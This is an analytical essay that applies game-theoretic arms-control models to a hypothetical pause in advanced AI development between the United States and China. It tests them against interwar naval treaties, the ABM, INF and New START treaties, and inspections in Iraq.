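Under some assumptions, the temptation to break a pause does not depend on p. Suppose a pause stops all work, and a side that breaks it always finishes before its rival can restart. Racing alone is then worth (1 − r) − rD − c, which is the earlier value of racing with p set to 1. In the running example, this is 0.75 for both the leader and the laggard. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has almost the same expression for the first developer to deploy AGI in a winner-takes-all market. The developer gets the prize if its system is safe, bears the damage if it is not, and pays for the investment either way.

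Whether a side breaks the pause then depends on what the pause is worth to it. If the pause simply leaves both sides where they are today, that value can be set at 0 for each. Let winning be a gain of 1 and a catastrophe a loss of L. Leaving aside the cost of the race, a side has no reason to race alone if

r > 1/(1 + L).

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a risk above 10% is enough to deter both sides. If it would be 99 times as bad, a risk above 1% is enough. At the 15% risk in Roussel and colleagues' model, a catastrophe has to be about 5.7 times as bad to deter them.

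The harm of losing does not appear in this condition either, because the side that breaks the pause has no competitor. If even a certain victory is not worth the risk, neither is an uncertain one, so both sides would also prefer the pause to an open race, whatever their odds of winning.

The result depends on the assumption that a lone racer is certain to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the side that pauses keeps working slowly, so a laggard that races alone wins only a third of the time and its starting position matters. The odds also matter if the other side discovers the breach and resumes its own work in time. The two sides may also value the pause differently, because a leader that expects to dominate the next decade gives up more by stopping than a laggard that expects to be dominated.

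### The United States and China

Roussel and colleagues and the RAND researchers have the United States and China in mind, but none of the models estimates either country's p. Even the time gap between leader and follower is usually an assumption. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause with the follower six months behind, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Measuring the gap would not be enough to determine p, because a six-month lead could be nearly decisive in a race with a clear finish but worth little in one that depends on an unexpected discovery.

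The two countries may also be trying to win different things. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States focuses more on building the most advanced models, and China possibly more on putting AI to wide use. If so, a country could lead in one respect and trail in the other. A ban on the most advanced models would then preserve one lead and remove the other, as the test-ban treaty did with large and small warheads, and both governments could believe it favoured their rival.

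US policy has favoured staying ahead. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership, and successive administrations have restricted exports of the technology that rivals need. After the call for a prohibition in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", citing the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This objection to stopping alone counts against a mutual pause only if China would join one and then break it.

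The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI but set no limits on its development.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control, their C, is rising and that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible. They cite open letters by researchers, new government safety institutes and opinion polls, including one in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that any government thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be several times the benefit of winning.

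The polls they cite are also American. In their model, a pause that preserves each side's odds of winning depends mainly on how much the laggard fears a catastrophe. If the United States is ahead, the Chinese government's estimate of that risk matters most, and American polls don't measure it.

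## What keeps a side from breaking a limit

A government that has joined a limit can still break it, and it can choose when. If it prepares in secret and starts racing while its rival is holding back, it gets a head start that is not accounted for in the joining condition.

### The keeping condition

A breakout means breaking a limit to get ahead before the rival can respond. Let q be a side's chance of winning after one. The race that follows has the same costs and dangers as any other, so a breakout is worth what racing was worth earlier, with q in place of p. The leader keeps the limit if

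x ≥ (1 − r)q − rD − c

and the laggard keeps it if 1 − x is at least as large as the same expression with the laggard's own q.

In the running example, a breakout is worth 0.9q − 0.15. If the limit is worth 0.60 to the leader, as the three-to-two ratio was, the leader keeps it as long as its q is at most 0.83. The laggard, which gets 0.40, keeps it as long as its own q is at most 0.61. For a leader with a 0.80 chance of winning an open race, a breakout is worthwhile if it raises that chance by a little over 0.03. The laggard starts from 0.20, so a breakout would have to triple its chance.

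These figures assume that the limit doesn't change either side's ability to race. If the leader has scrapped ships to reach the ratio, its chance of winning a new race might be only 0.60. A breakout would then have to add 0.23 to that chance to be worthwhile, so the leader has less reason to cheat. The laggard has more reason to cheat, because its chance would now start at 0.40.

### How inspection works

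If a rival could detect a breach and respond immediately, the cheater would have no head start, and q would equal p. The keeping condition would then be the same as the joining condition, and both sides would keep any limit they had been willing to join. The longer detection takes, the further q rises above p. Inspectors therefore need to keep the head start short, even if they can't make cheating impossible.

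A head start of a given size adds most to q when the sides are close, because a small advantage rarely changes the result of a race that is already one-sided. Suppose the head start triples the cheater's odds. A side with even odds then has odds of three to one, so its chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.75. A leader's chance rises only from 0.95 to 0.98, and a laggard's only from 0.05 to 0.14.

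Some limit can satisfy both keeping conditions only if the two values of q add up to no more than 1.44. This is the same cut-off as for rivals who disagree about who would win. With a head start that triples the odds:

| Leader's p | Leader's q | Laggard's q | Sum | Values of x that both would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1.48 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 1.44 | About 0.64 only |
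| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 1.35 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 0.72 to 0.92 |

Evenly matched rivals cannot keep any limit in this case, although they would have joined one worth anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70. If better inspection halves the head start, the odds of winning rise by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 3, according to the formula that Roussel and colleagues used for a state racing alone. Evenly matched rivals can then keep any limit worth between 0.42 and 0.58.

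Evenly matched rivals waste the most by racing, so they are eager to accept a limit, but they also need the best inspection to keep to it.

### The threat of a return to racing

A breakout may bring only a temporary advantage. If the rivalry continues for decades, the rival eventually responds, and both sides return to an open race. This prospect deters a government more if it cares more about the future. Game theorists measure that concern with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a benefit of 1 next year.

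Suppose the prize is at stake again every year. A side that keeps the limit gets x each year. A side that breaks it gets B in the first year, while its rival is unprepared, and then V, the value of an open race, in every later year. Keeping the limit is at least as good if

x ≥ (1 − δ)B + δV, or δ ≥ (B − x)/(B − V).

For the laggard, 1 − x takes the place of x.

Suppose the leader has a 0.8 chance of winning an open race and the limit is again worth 0.60 to it. Suppose also that either side would be certain to win in the year it broke out, so B is 0.75 for both. V is 0.57 for the leader and 0.03 for the laggard. The leader then keeps the limit if δ is at least 0.15/0.18, or 0.83, while the laggard keeps it if δ is at least 0.35/0.72, or 0.49.

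The leader would gain less than the laggard by cheating (0.15 against 0.35), but it has to be more patient to resist, because it would lose only 0.03 a year if racing resumed, while the laggard would lose 0.37. If the leader's chance of winning an open race were 0.83, racing would be worth almost as much to it as the limit, and it would keep the limit only if δ were at least 0.98. So when the limit's terms are fixed, the threat of renewed racing deters a secure leader least.

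Better terms for the leader can make up for this. If the limit is worth 0.65 to the leader, both sides keep it when δ is at least 0.56, the same threshold as for two evenly matched rivals who split the prize equally. Once the terms reflect the lead, the odds of winning no longer affect how patient the two sides have to be.

Inspection strengthens the threat of a response by letting the rival respond sooner. With the limit at 0.60, a leader whose rival would take two years to respond will keep to the limit only if its annual discount factor, δ, is at least 0.91. If the rival would respond within a month, δ only has to be at least 0.11, and hardly any government is impatient enough to fall below that.

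None of this helps if a breakout can win the race for good. The victim of a breach may also be tempted to forgive it, since a new limit would be better for both sides than racing. A government that expects to be forgiven is less deterred from cheating.

### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

If good inspection can hold q close to p, states that want a limit should usually be able to keep one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree on one. They put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output. They point out that a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect it, which casts doubt on the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating.

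States do sometimes make arms control agreements. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* studies 22 made since the end of the First World War, many of which other research on arms control leaves out. These cover only one region and exclude nuclear treaties. According to Coe and Vaynman, states made most of their arms control agreements in the second half of the twentieth century.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a settlement of their disputes or takes costly action, such as war or an arms build-up of its own. The other state can invest in weapons at a cost of k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. Success is obvious to both. Once the monitoring state learns of cheating, the deal ends and both sides go back to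 behaving as they would without one. In the simplest case, a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where S is the total that the deal saves the two states, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with new weapons than under the punishment. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the largest reward for good behaviour that the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it.

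For example, suppose each round's disputes are worth 1 and δ is 0.95, so all rounds together are worth 20. Investing costs 0.1 a round and succeeds 10% of the time. The state that might arm could get 8 by fighting now, and its rival would tolerate the arming if there were no deal. S is then the expected cost of arming, about 0.69. If new weapons would raise what the state could get by fighting to 10, a 4% chance of detecting each failed attempt is enough to support a deal. If they would raise it to 12, the chance has to be about 36%.

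Enough access could always provide that level of detection. Coe and Vaynman therefore conclude that if inspection did nothing except reveal cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to arm. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would do no better than without a deal, as in the running example when q equals p.

But a team that checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. This creates what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. Access has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If even the least access that would deter cheating reveals too much, no deal is possible.

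In the running example, a leader that gets 0.60 from a limit breaks it once its chance of winning, q, passes 0.83. If its inspectors learned enough about the laggard's defences to raise q from 0.80 to 0.85, breaking the limit would be worth 0.615, more than the 0.60 from keeping it. The laggard could foresee this and refuse to admit inspectors, even if it had no intention of cheating. It could also offer the leader better terms, but only as long as its own remaining share was worth keeping.

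Coe and Vaynman's appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to the case where both states can arm and be inspected. A severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal.

### Iraq and its inspectors

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed the suspension.

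The United States could not verify Iraq's compliance from outside. Iraq had hidden how far its nuclear programme had advanced before the Gulf War, and afterwards it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. American intelligence agencies later considered the lack of direct evidence of violations unsurprising because Iraq was so good at concealment.

At the same time, the United States was helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. According to research by Gregory Koblentz, on which Coe and Vaynman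 draw, almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. An older explanation of the obstruction is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, but Koblentz found no evidence for this and a good deal of evidence against it.

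The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are strong evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's further claim, that the two countries would have avoided war without the trade-off, is harder to accept. A government trying to remove Saddam might not have left him in power even if he had proved he was disarmed.

### Counting ships, silos and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how much inspection each limit would have needed. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and conscription created reserves of trained men that were hard to measure, so limits on these forces would have required inspectors on the ground. France insisted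 on inspectors, but Britain refused, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Britain feared that if France found out, it would stop relying on the British promise to defend it against Germany.

Satellites made some nuclear limits possible without inspectors. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. By 1972 each country could use satellites to reliably count the other's missile silos, though not the missiles themselves, so SALT I limited launchers.

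The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could hide from satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself, and the negotiators eventually settled on narrower ones. Under the American plan, inspectors would have access to one production plant, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments came to think this safe enough. Since the ban itself was the same as before, the change in inspections is a plausible reason why the second round of talks succeeded, although Soviet policy was changing in many other ways at the time.

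Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they differ in period, weapons and participants. The arms races they cover account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that the trade-off matters, but it doesn't show how often the trade-off was the decisive obstacle. Coe and Vaynman also claim that a deal is always possible without the trade-off, but this assumes that the states can divide a settlement in any proportion and adjust it every round. When the only practical limit is an equal ban, the state that is ahead may refuse it even if inspection is harmless.

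### Technologies with civilian twins

Cheating is harder to detect when the forbidden activity resembles a permitted one. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. They argue that this overlap makes arms control harder by changing what information states can obtain and would have to reveal, but does not by itself prevent it. For example, states have managed to limit rockets even though rockets launch satellites as well as warheads.

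They apply the argument to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Its editors summarise the chapter as arguing that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical and closely integrated with the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. An inspector trying to tell them apart would need access to both military and commercial secrets, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe would be severe.

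One proposal is to make military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and enforce common standards for military systems, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices, to avoid exclusion from profitable markets, or to get government help with the cost of complying.

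This could make a limit on military uses easier to check. It would help much less with a pause on the most advanced AI, because a system built for civilian purposes may be just as dangerous as a military one. A state that wanted to cheat would also have a reason to pass off its military systems as civilian, so the cartel would still need some way to check which systems really are civilian.

Other chapters in the collection bear on how much a breakout could achieve. Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If so, a secret lead in AI would be worth less than many people fear. Karl Mueller in effect replies that governments act on what they believe. A state that wrongly thinks its rival will soon be capable of such a strike may attack first, and one that wrongly expects a decisive victory may break a limit.

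### A pause with a shrinking response time

The head start from a breakout can also grow while both sides comply. Gan modelled this for a pause in AI development by a leader and a follower six months behind. The model was inspired by the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader's methods. At first, copying supplies 81% of its progress. If the leader stops while the follower continues, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover a breach and restart.

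During the pause, both countries stop trying to make AI more capable but continue their safety research. They also keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster. A programme that starts one year into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months.

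Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breach. Gan's example uses different units from the running example. A pause that both countries keep is worth 2.5 to each, a successful breakout 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival races ahead 0.6. A cheater caught in time ends up in an open race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

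As the response time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that 32% chance, and faster monitoring costs more. A country will give up at most 1.5 in payoff for monitoring, which is the difference between its payoffs from the pause and from an open race.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
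| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up and the pause is worth the same as the open race. By month 24 the pause is worth less. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain cooperation through month 31.8. The model stops there because a later breach would not have time to succeed before the example's 36-month pause is scheduled to end. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot sustain a pause even at the start.

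A delay in restarting also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs two months to resume work after discovering a breach, cooperation lasts only through month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. But if the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this, cooperation lasts through month 25.5, because the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

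Cooperation between similar rivals can last less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, no pause between them could begin. If the two are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, and how long cooperation can last depends on how large a lead has to be to matter. It can last until month 12.4 if a lead must be 12 months to matter, but cannot start if six months is enough. This matches the earlier finding that a head start is most tempting when the sides are level.

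A lead can also make the laggard harder to keep within the limit. In Gan's model, if the leader would get 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, cooperation ends at month 10.8. This is consistent with the result that a secure leader is the hardest to deter, because that result held the terms of the limit fixed, whereas Gan's pause, like the one in Roussel and colleagues' model, preserves the lead. The same pattern appears in the running example when a freeze is worth 0.80 to the leader. A certain victory is worth only 0.75, so the leader never gains by breaking out, but the laggard keeps the freeze only if δ is at least 0.76.

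The leader must also be willing to restart the race. Under the payoffs above it would be, because an open race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. Those payoffs assume a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. In the AI Futures Project scenario from which Gan takes several inputs, that chance is about 80%, and the leader would rather wait than race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from breaking the limit. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough to make the threat to restart the race credible, and cooperation can be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

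All these dates depend on assumptions. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan assumes values for the growth of computing power, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. In the main example, Gan also assumes that a country can restart without delay and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real pause would last.

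The value of a breakout is the most doubtful of these inputs. In the main example, if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would overtake the leader. But the leader would restart with far better research and still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it against the leader straight away. Even with enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time, so a government that feared an irrational rival would want much more monitoring.

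The monitoring cost in the model covers only money and other resources. Coe and Vaynman think that inspectors' budgets are usually trivial next to the cost of arming, and that the main drawback of inspection is the secrets it reveals. If they are right, the expense of monitoring alone would rarely end a pause as early as month 18.9. But a country might refuse even cheap inspections from the start if they would show its rival how to copy its best AI or attack its data centres.

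## How long arms treaties lasted and what ended them

Gan's main example is a pause planned to last 36 months. The best-known arms treaties lasted much longer. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships for 13 years, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences for almost 30, and the INF Treaty banned a class of missiles for 31. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years and expired in February 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, although the Soviet Union violated it from the beginning.

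If the theory is right, how long a treaty lasts should depend on who was ahead when governments signed it, what each side expected from continuing the race, how the limit affected the lead, and how soon a rival would notice a breach. A change in any of these conditions could end the treaty.

### Why the strongest naval power accepted parity

When the First World War ended, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning new capital ships. The United States was in the best position to win a race. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan had 55% as many capital ships as the Americans but only 18% of their GDP. Britain was the laggard even though it still had the largest fleet. Its economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and the National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes a warning among British leaders that "we may see ourselves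 outdistanced" by American building unless Britain accepted "overwhelming expenditure".

US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, some of them unfinished, and to accept parity with Britain. By contrast, a leader with a 0.8 chance of winning in the running example refuses an equal ceiling, because racing is worth 0.57 to it.

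The offer makes more sense if Congress was unlikely to pay for the race. Senator William Borah had tried to stop battleship building by cutting the navy's funds, and introduced a resolution telling the president to call a conference on limits. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, President Harding resisted at first, then gave in to a modified version that both houses passed. The National Interest reports that the vote was overwhelming and followed the public mood.

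Suppose the United States had an 80% chance of outbuilding Britain if Congress paid for the ships, and an even chance if it didn't. With the example's costs, the administration should have accepted parity if it thought Congress was less than about 74% likely to pay. Melvin Laird made a similar calculation about missile defences half a century later.

Each government probably saw its own difficulties more clearly than its rival's. British leaders worried about American shipyards, while the American administration faced a Congress that wanted to spend less. Mutual pessimism of this kind makes an equal split easier to accept.

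### Japan's ratio and the Pacific bases

Japan wanted seven tons of capital ships for every ten American tons but settled for six. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, led the delegation. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he thought mutual limits could benefit Japan, because the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests. His chief naval aide, Katō Kanji, spoke for officers who thought war with the United States was inevitable and wanted at least the seven-to-ten ratio.

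Both men accepted that the United States would win a building race, because its industry could build far more ships than Japan's, but they disagreed about what the limit was worth. The minister concluded that an unlimited race was hopeless. His aide concluded that Japan needed a larger fleet before a war began, because the United States could pull ahead once it had.

A simple calculation reproduces the minister's case. If influence were proportional to fleets, a ratio of ten to six would give the United States a 0.625 share of influence and Japan 0.375. If each side's chance of winning a race were proportional to its economy, the American chance would be about 0.85 and the Japanese 0.15. In the running example, racing would be worth about 0.61 to the United States and slightly less than zero to Japan. On these figures, Japan gained a great deal from the ratio and the United States barely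 gained, so Congress's reluctance was important to the American decision about Japan as well.

American negotiators also knew how far Japan would compromise. A codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley, which the State Department and the army jointly funded, had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference. According to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*, his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months and learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept. This knowledge removed most of the guesswork that, in Slantchev and Tarar's account, leads to failed offers.

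The codebreakers' work probably mattered less than its fame suggests. Moving from a 10:7 ratio to 10:6 reduced Japan's limit by 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed, and raised the American share of the two countries' combined tonnage only from 0.59 to 0.625. Japan had good reason to sign at either ratio. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes the decrypts as "of mixed importance".

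In return, Japan also obtained limits on American and British bases. Article XIX of the treaty barred the United States from building new bases or fortifications in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, though Hawaii was exempt. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa and several groups of smaller islands. An American fleet would have had to fight near Japan without a strong base nearby. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, argues that this made Japan the dominant military power in the western Pacific. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the combined limits on ships and bases as an attempt to make defence easier than attack there.

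The treaty therefore preserved the United States' lead in overall navy size and Japan's advantage close to home. A government that cared most about its own waters could value its share at much more than 0.375.

### What the treaty limited

The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists the ships that each power could keep and sets lower or higher ceilings for the fleets that would eventually replace them:

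| | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Ceiling after replacement | Ceiling for aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |

France and Italy each had a ceiling of 175,000 tons for capital ships and 60,000 for carriers. The five-to-three ratio between the United States and Japan applied almost exactly from the start, but Britain began with 16% more tonnage than the United States despite their agreed parity. That gap would narrow to 6% once each country had completed the two new ships it was allowed, and would close only as new ships replaced old ones.

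With a few exceptions, no country could begin building a replacement battleship until November 1931. The signatories also had to disable surplus ships within six months of the treaty taking effect and scrap them within eighteen, so a country that changed its mind would have had to rebuild them.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it laid the keel of a new capital ship or carrier, and how large the ship would be. Battleships were easy to watch, so a secret programme had little chance of producing a decisive lead. A government also had to give two years' notice before leaving. These rules held each side's breakout chance, q in the keeping condition, close to its chance in an open race.

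### Cruisers and the Japanese withdrawal

The treaty let countries build as many other warships as they liked, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. The main naval powers soon built cruisers up to the maximum size. The ten-to-six ratio still held for battleships, but it covered a shrinking share of the two navies' spending.

Each country could also convert into carriers two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. According to a U.S. Navy history, the signatories had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances, so they still had room to build carriers.

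The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers but failed, mainly because the Americans and British could not agree on terms. Three years later, they set ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the London Naval Treaty. Japan could have about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and the same tonnage in submarines. The treaty's first article also postponed all replacement battleships until after 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

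Observers could not easily check the tonnage of the cruisers they counted. Some Japanese heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* records that both Japan and Germany cheated on their interwar commitments. The extra tonnage made Japan's ships slightly better but was unlikely to decide an arms race.

By 1934 Japan had built close to its treaty ceilings, while Congress had left much of the American allowance unused, so the actual ratio was better for Japan than the treaty ratio. In March 1934 Congress authorised the US navy to build up to the treaty limits. Japan could now expect its relative strength to fall if it stayed in the treaty.

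Opponents of the limits had also taken control of the Japanese navy. In November 1930 a gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had pushed the London treaty through, and in 1932 naval officers murdered another prime minister. The navy then forced out leading admirals who had supported the treaties. At talks in 1934, Japan demanded the same ceiling as the United States and Britain, and both refused. On 29 December Japan gave notice that it was ending the Washington treaty. Under that treaty's rules, one country's notice ended the limits for all five at the end of 1936.

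With the costs in the running example, Japan should have preferred an open race to a share of 0.375 only if it put its chance of winning above 0.58. That would have been very optimistic for a country with so much less industry than the United States. Its admirals hoped to make up for having fewer ships by building better ones, with battleships bigger than any the United States could fit through the Panama Canal. They could also point out that Congress had been slow to pay for ships for more than a decade, but in 1940 it authorised a 70% expansion of the American fleet.

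Japan's aims had changed too. It had seized Manchuria in 1931, and a fleet that could defend its own waters might not keep the United States out of a larger war in Asia. The National Interest calls the treaty a truce that ended when great-power competition returned. The change in aims explains why Japan wanted more than the ratio allowed, but not why it expected to get more by racing.

### The ABM Treaty

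In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union cut the ABM Treaty's allowance from two missile-defence sites each to one. The United States was ahead in the technology, but neither country expected an arms race to give it a working defence, because an opponent could add warheads more cheaply than the defender could add interceptors. The United States therefore gave up a lead that was worth little at the time when it accepted an equal limit. It closed its only site in 1976, while the Soviet Union kept one around Moscow.

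A nationwide missile defence would have needed large radars, which take years to build and are easy to see in satellite photographs. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not permit it. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived the dispute, most likely because one radar left the Soviet Union far from a working defence, which gave the United States time to respond.

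After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States began to worry about threats from smaller countries. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, a paper for the think tank CSBA, writes that North Korea's missile test of August 1998 and concern about Iraq and Iran led President Clinton to seek changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia would not agree. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June.

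Stopping a few North Korean missiles was much easier than stopping a Soviet attack, so the United States had more to gain from building a defence than in 1972. It also had less to fear from Russia's response. The threat of a new arms race deters the leading country least when its lead is secure, and Russia in 2001 was in no condition to race. In May 2002, a few weeks before the treaty ended, the two countries signed another agreement that would cut each side's deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Edelman, a former senior Pentagon official, calls the negotiation relatively quick and easy.

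Russia may have responded to the American withdrawal later. In March 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons that could evade missile defences, and said Russia had developed them because the United States had left the treaty. He had an interest in blaming the Americans, but the weapons fit his explanation. If he was right, the Bush administration correctly judged Russia's immediate response but not its long-term one.

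### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had more than twice as many, so it destroyed 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846.

The Soviet Union's advantage was smaller than its lead in missile numbers. In 1983 the United States began putting missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory, but Soviet missiles of this class could not reach the United States. The Soviet Union could have stayed ahead in numbers and still been less safe. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on arms and improve relations with the West.

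The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. By then other countries were building missiles of the banned kind, and Russia was closer to many of them than the United States was. Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defence minister, complained to his American counterpart in 2005 and again in 2007, when he said Russia wanted such missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Edelman reports that Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, replied, "You are on your own." Russia and the United States proposed at the United Nations that other countries join the ban, but none would.

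Edelman writes that around 2008 Russia apparently decided to develop missiles in the forbidden range, including the 9M729. The United States publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own, which Edelman considers an attempt to distract. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

If his account is right, Russia's choice to cheat and stay in the treaty follows from the keeping condition. Leaving openly would have freed the United States to put similar missiles near Russian borders again, whereas cheating allowed Russia to have its own missiles while the Americans still held back. Inspections had stopped and an observer had to infer a missile's range from its tests, so Russia could expect proving the breach to take years.

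The American response was also slow. The treaty banned only missiles launched from land, so the United States could cover the same targets from ships and aircraft and had little immediate need to match the Russian missile. The United States eventually had its own reasons to leave, since China had built a large force of missiles in the banned range and some American strategists wanted similar ones in Asia. Edelman defends the withdrawal by arguing that the treaty limited only two countries and only one was complying.

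### New START and what followed it

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Neither country was clearly ahead. When the treaty took effect in February 2011, Russia declared 1,537 warheads and the United States 1,800. Russia was retiring old missiles faster than it was replacing them, so it would have fallen behind at the start of an arms race. The equal limits gave Russia time to recover, and Edelman notes that it later increased its warheads.

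The two sides exchanged data and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites at such a time. He had also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections between enemies to create this kind of danger. Both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits.

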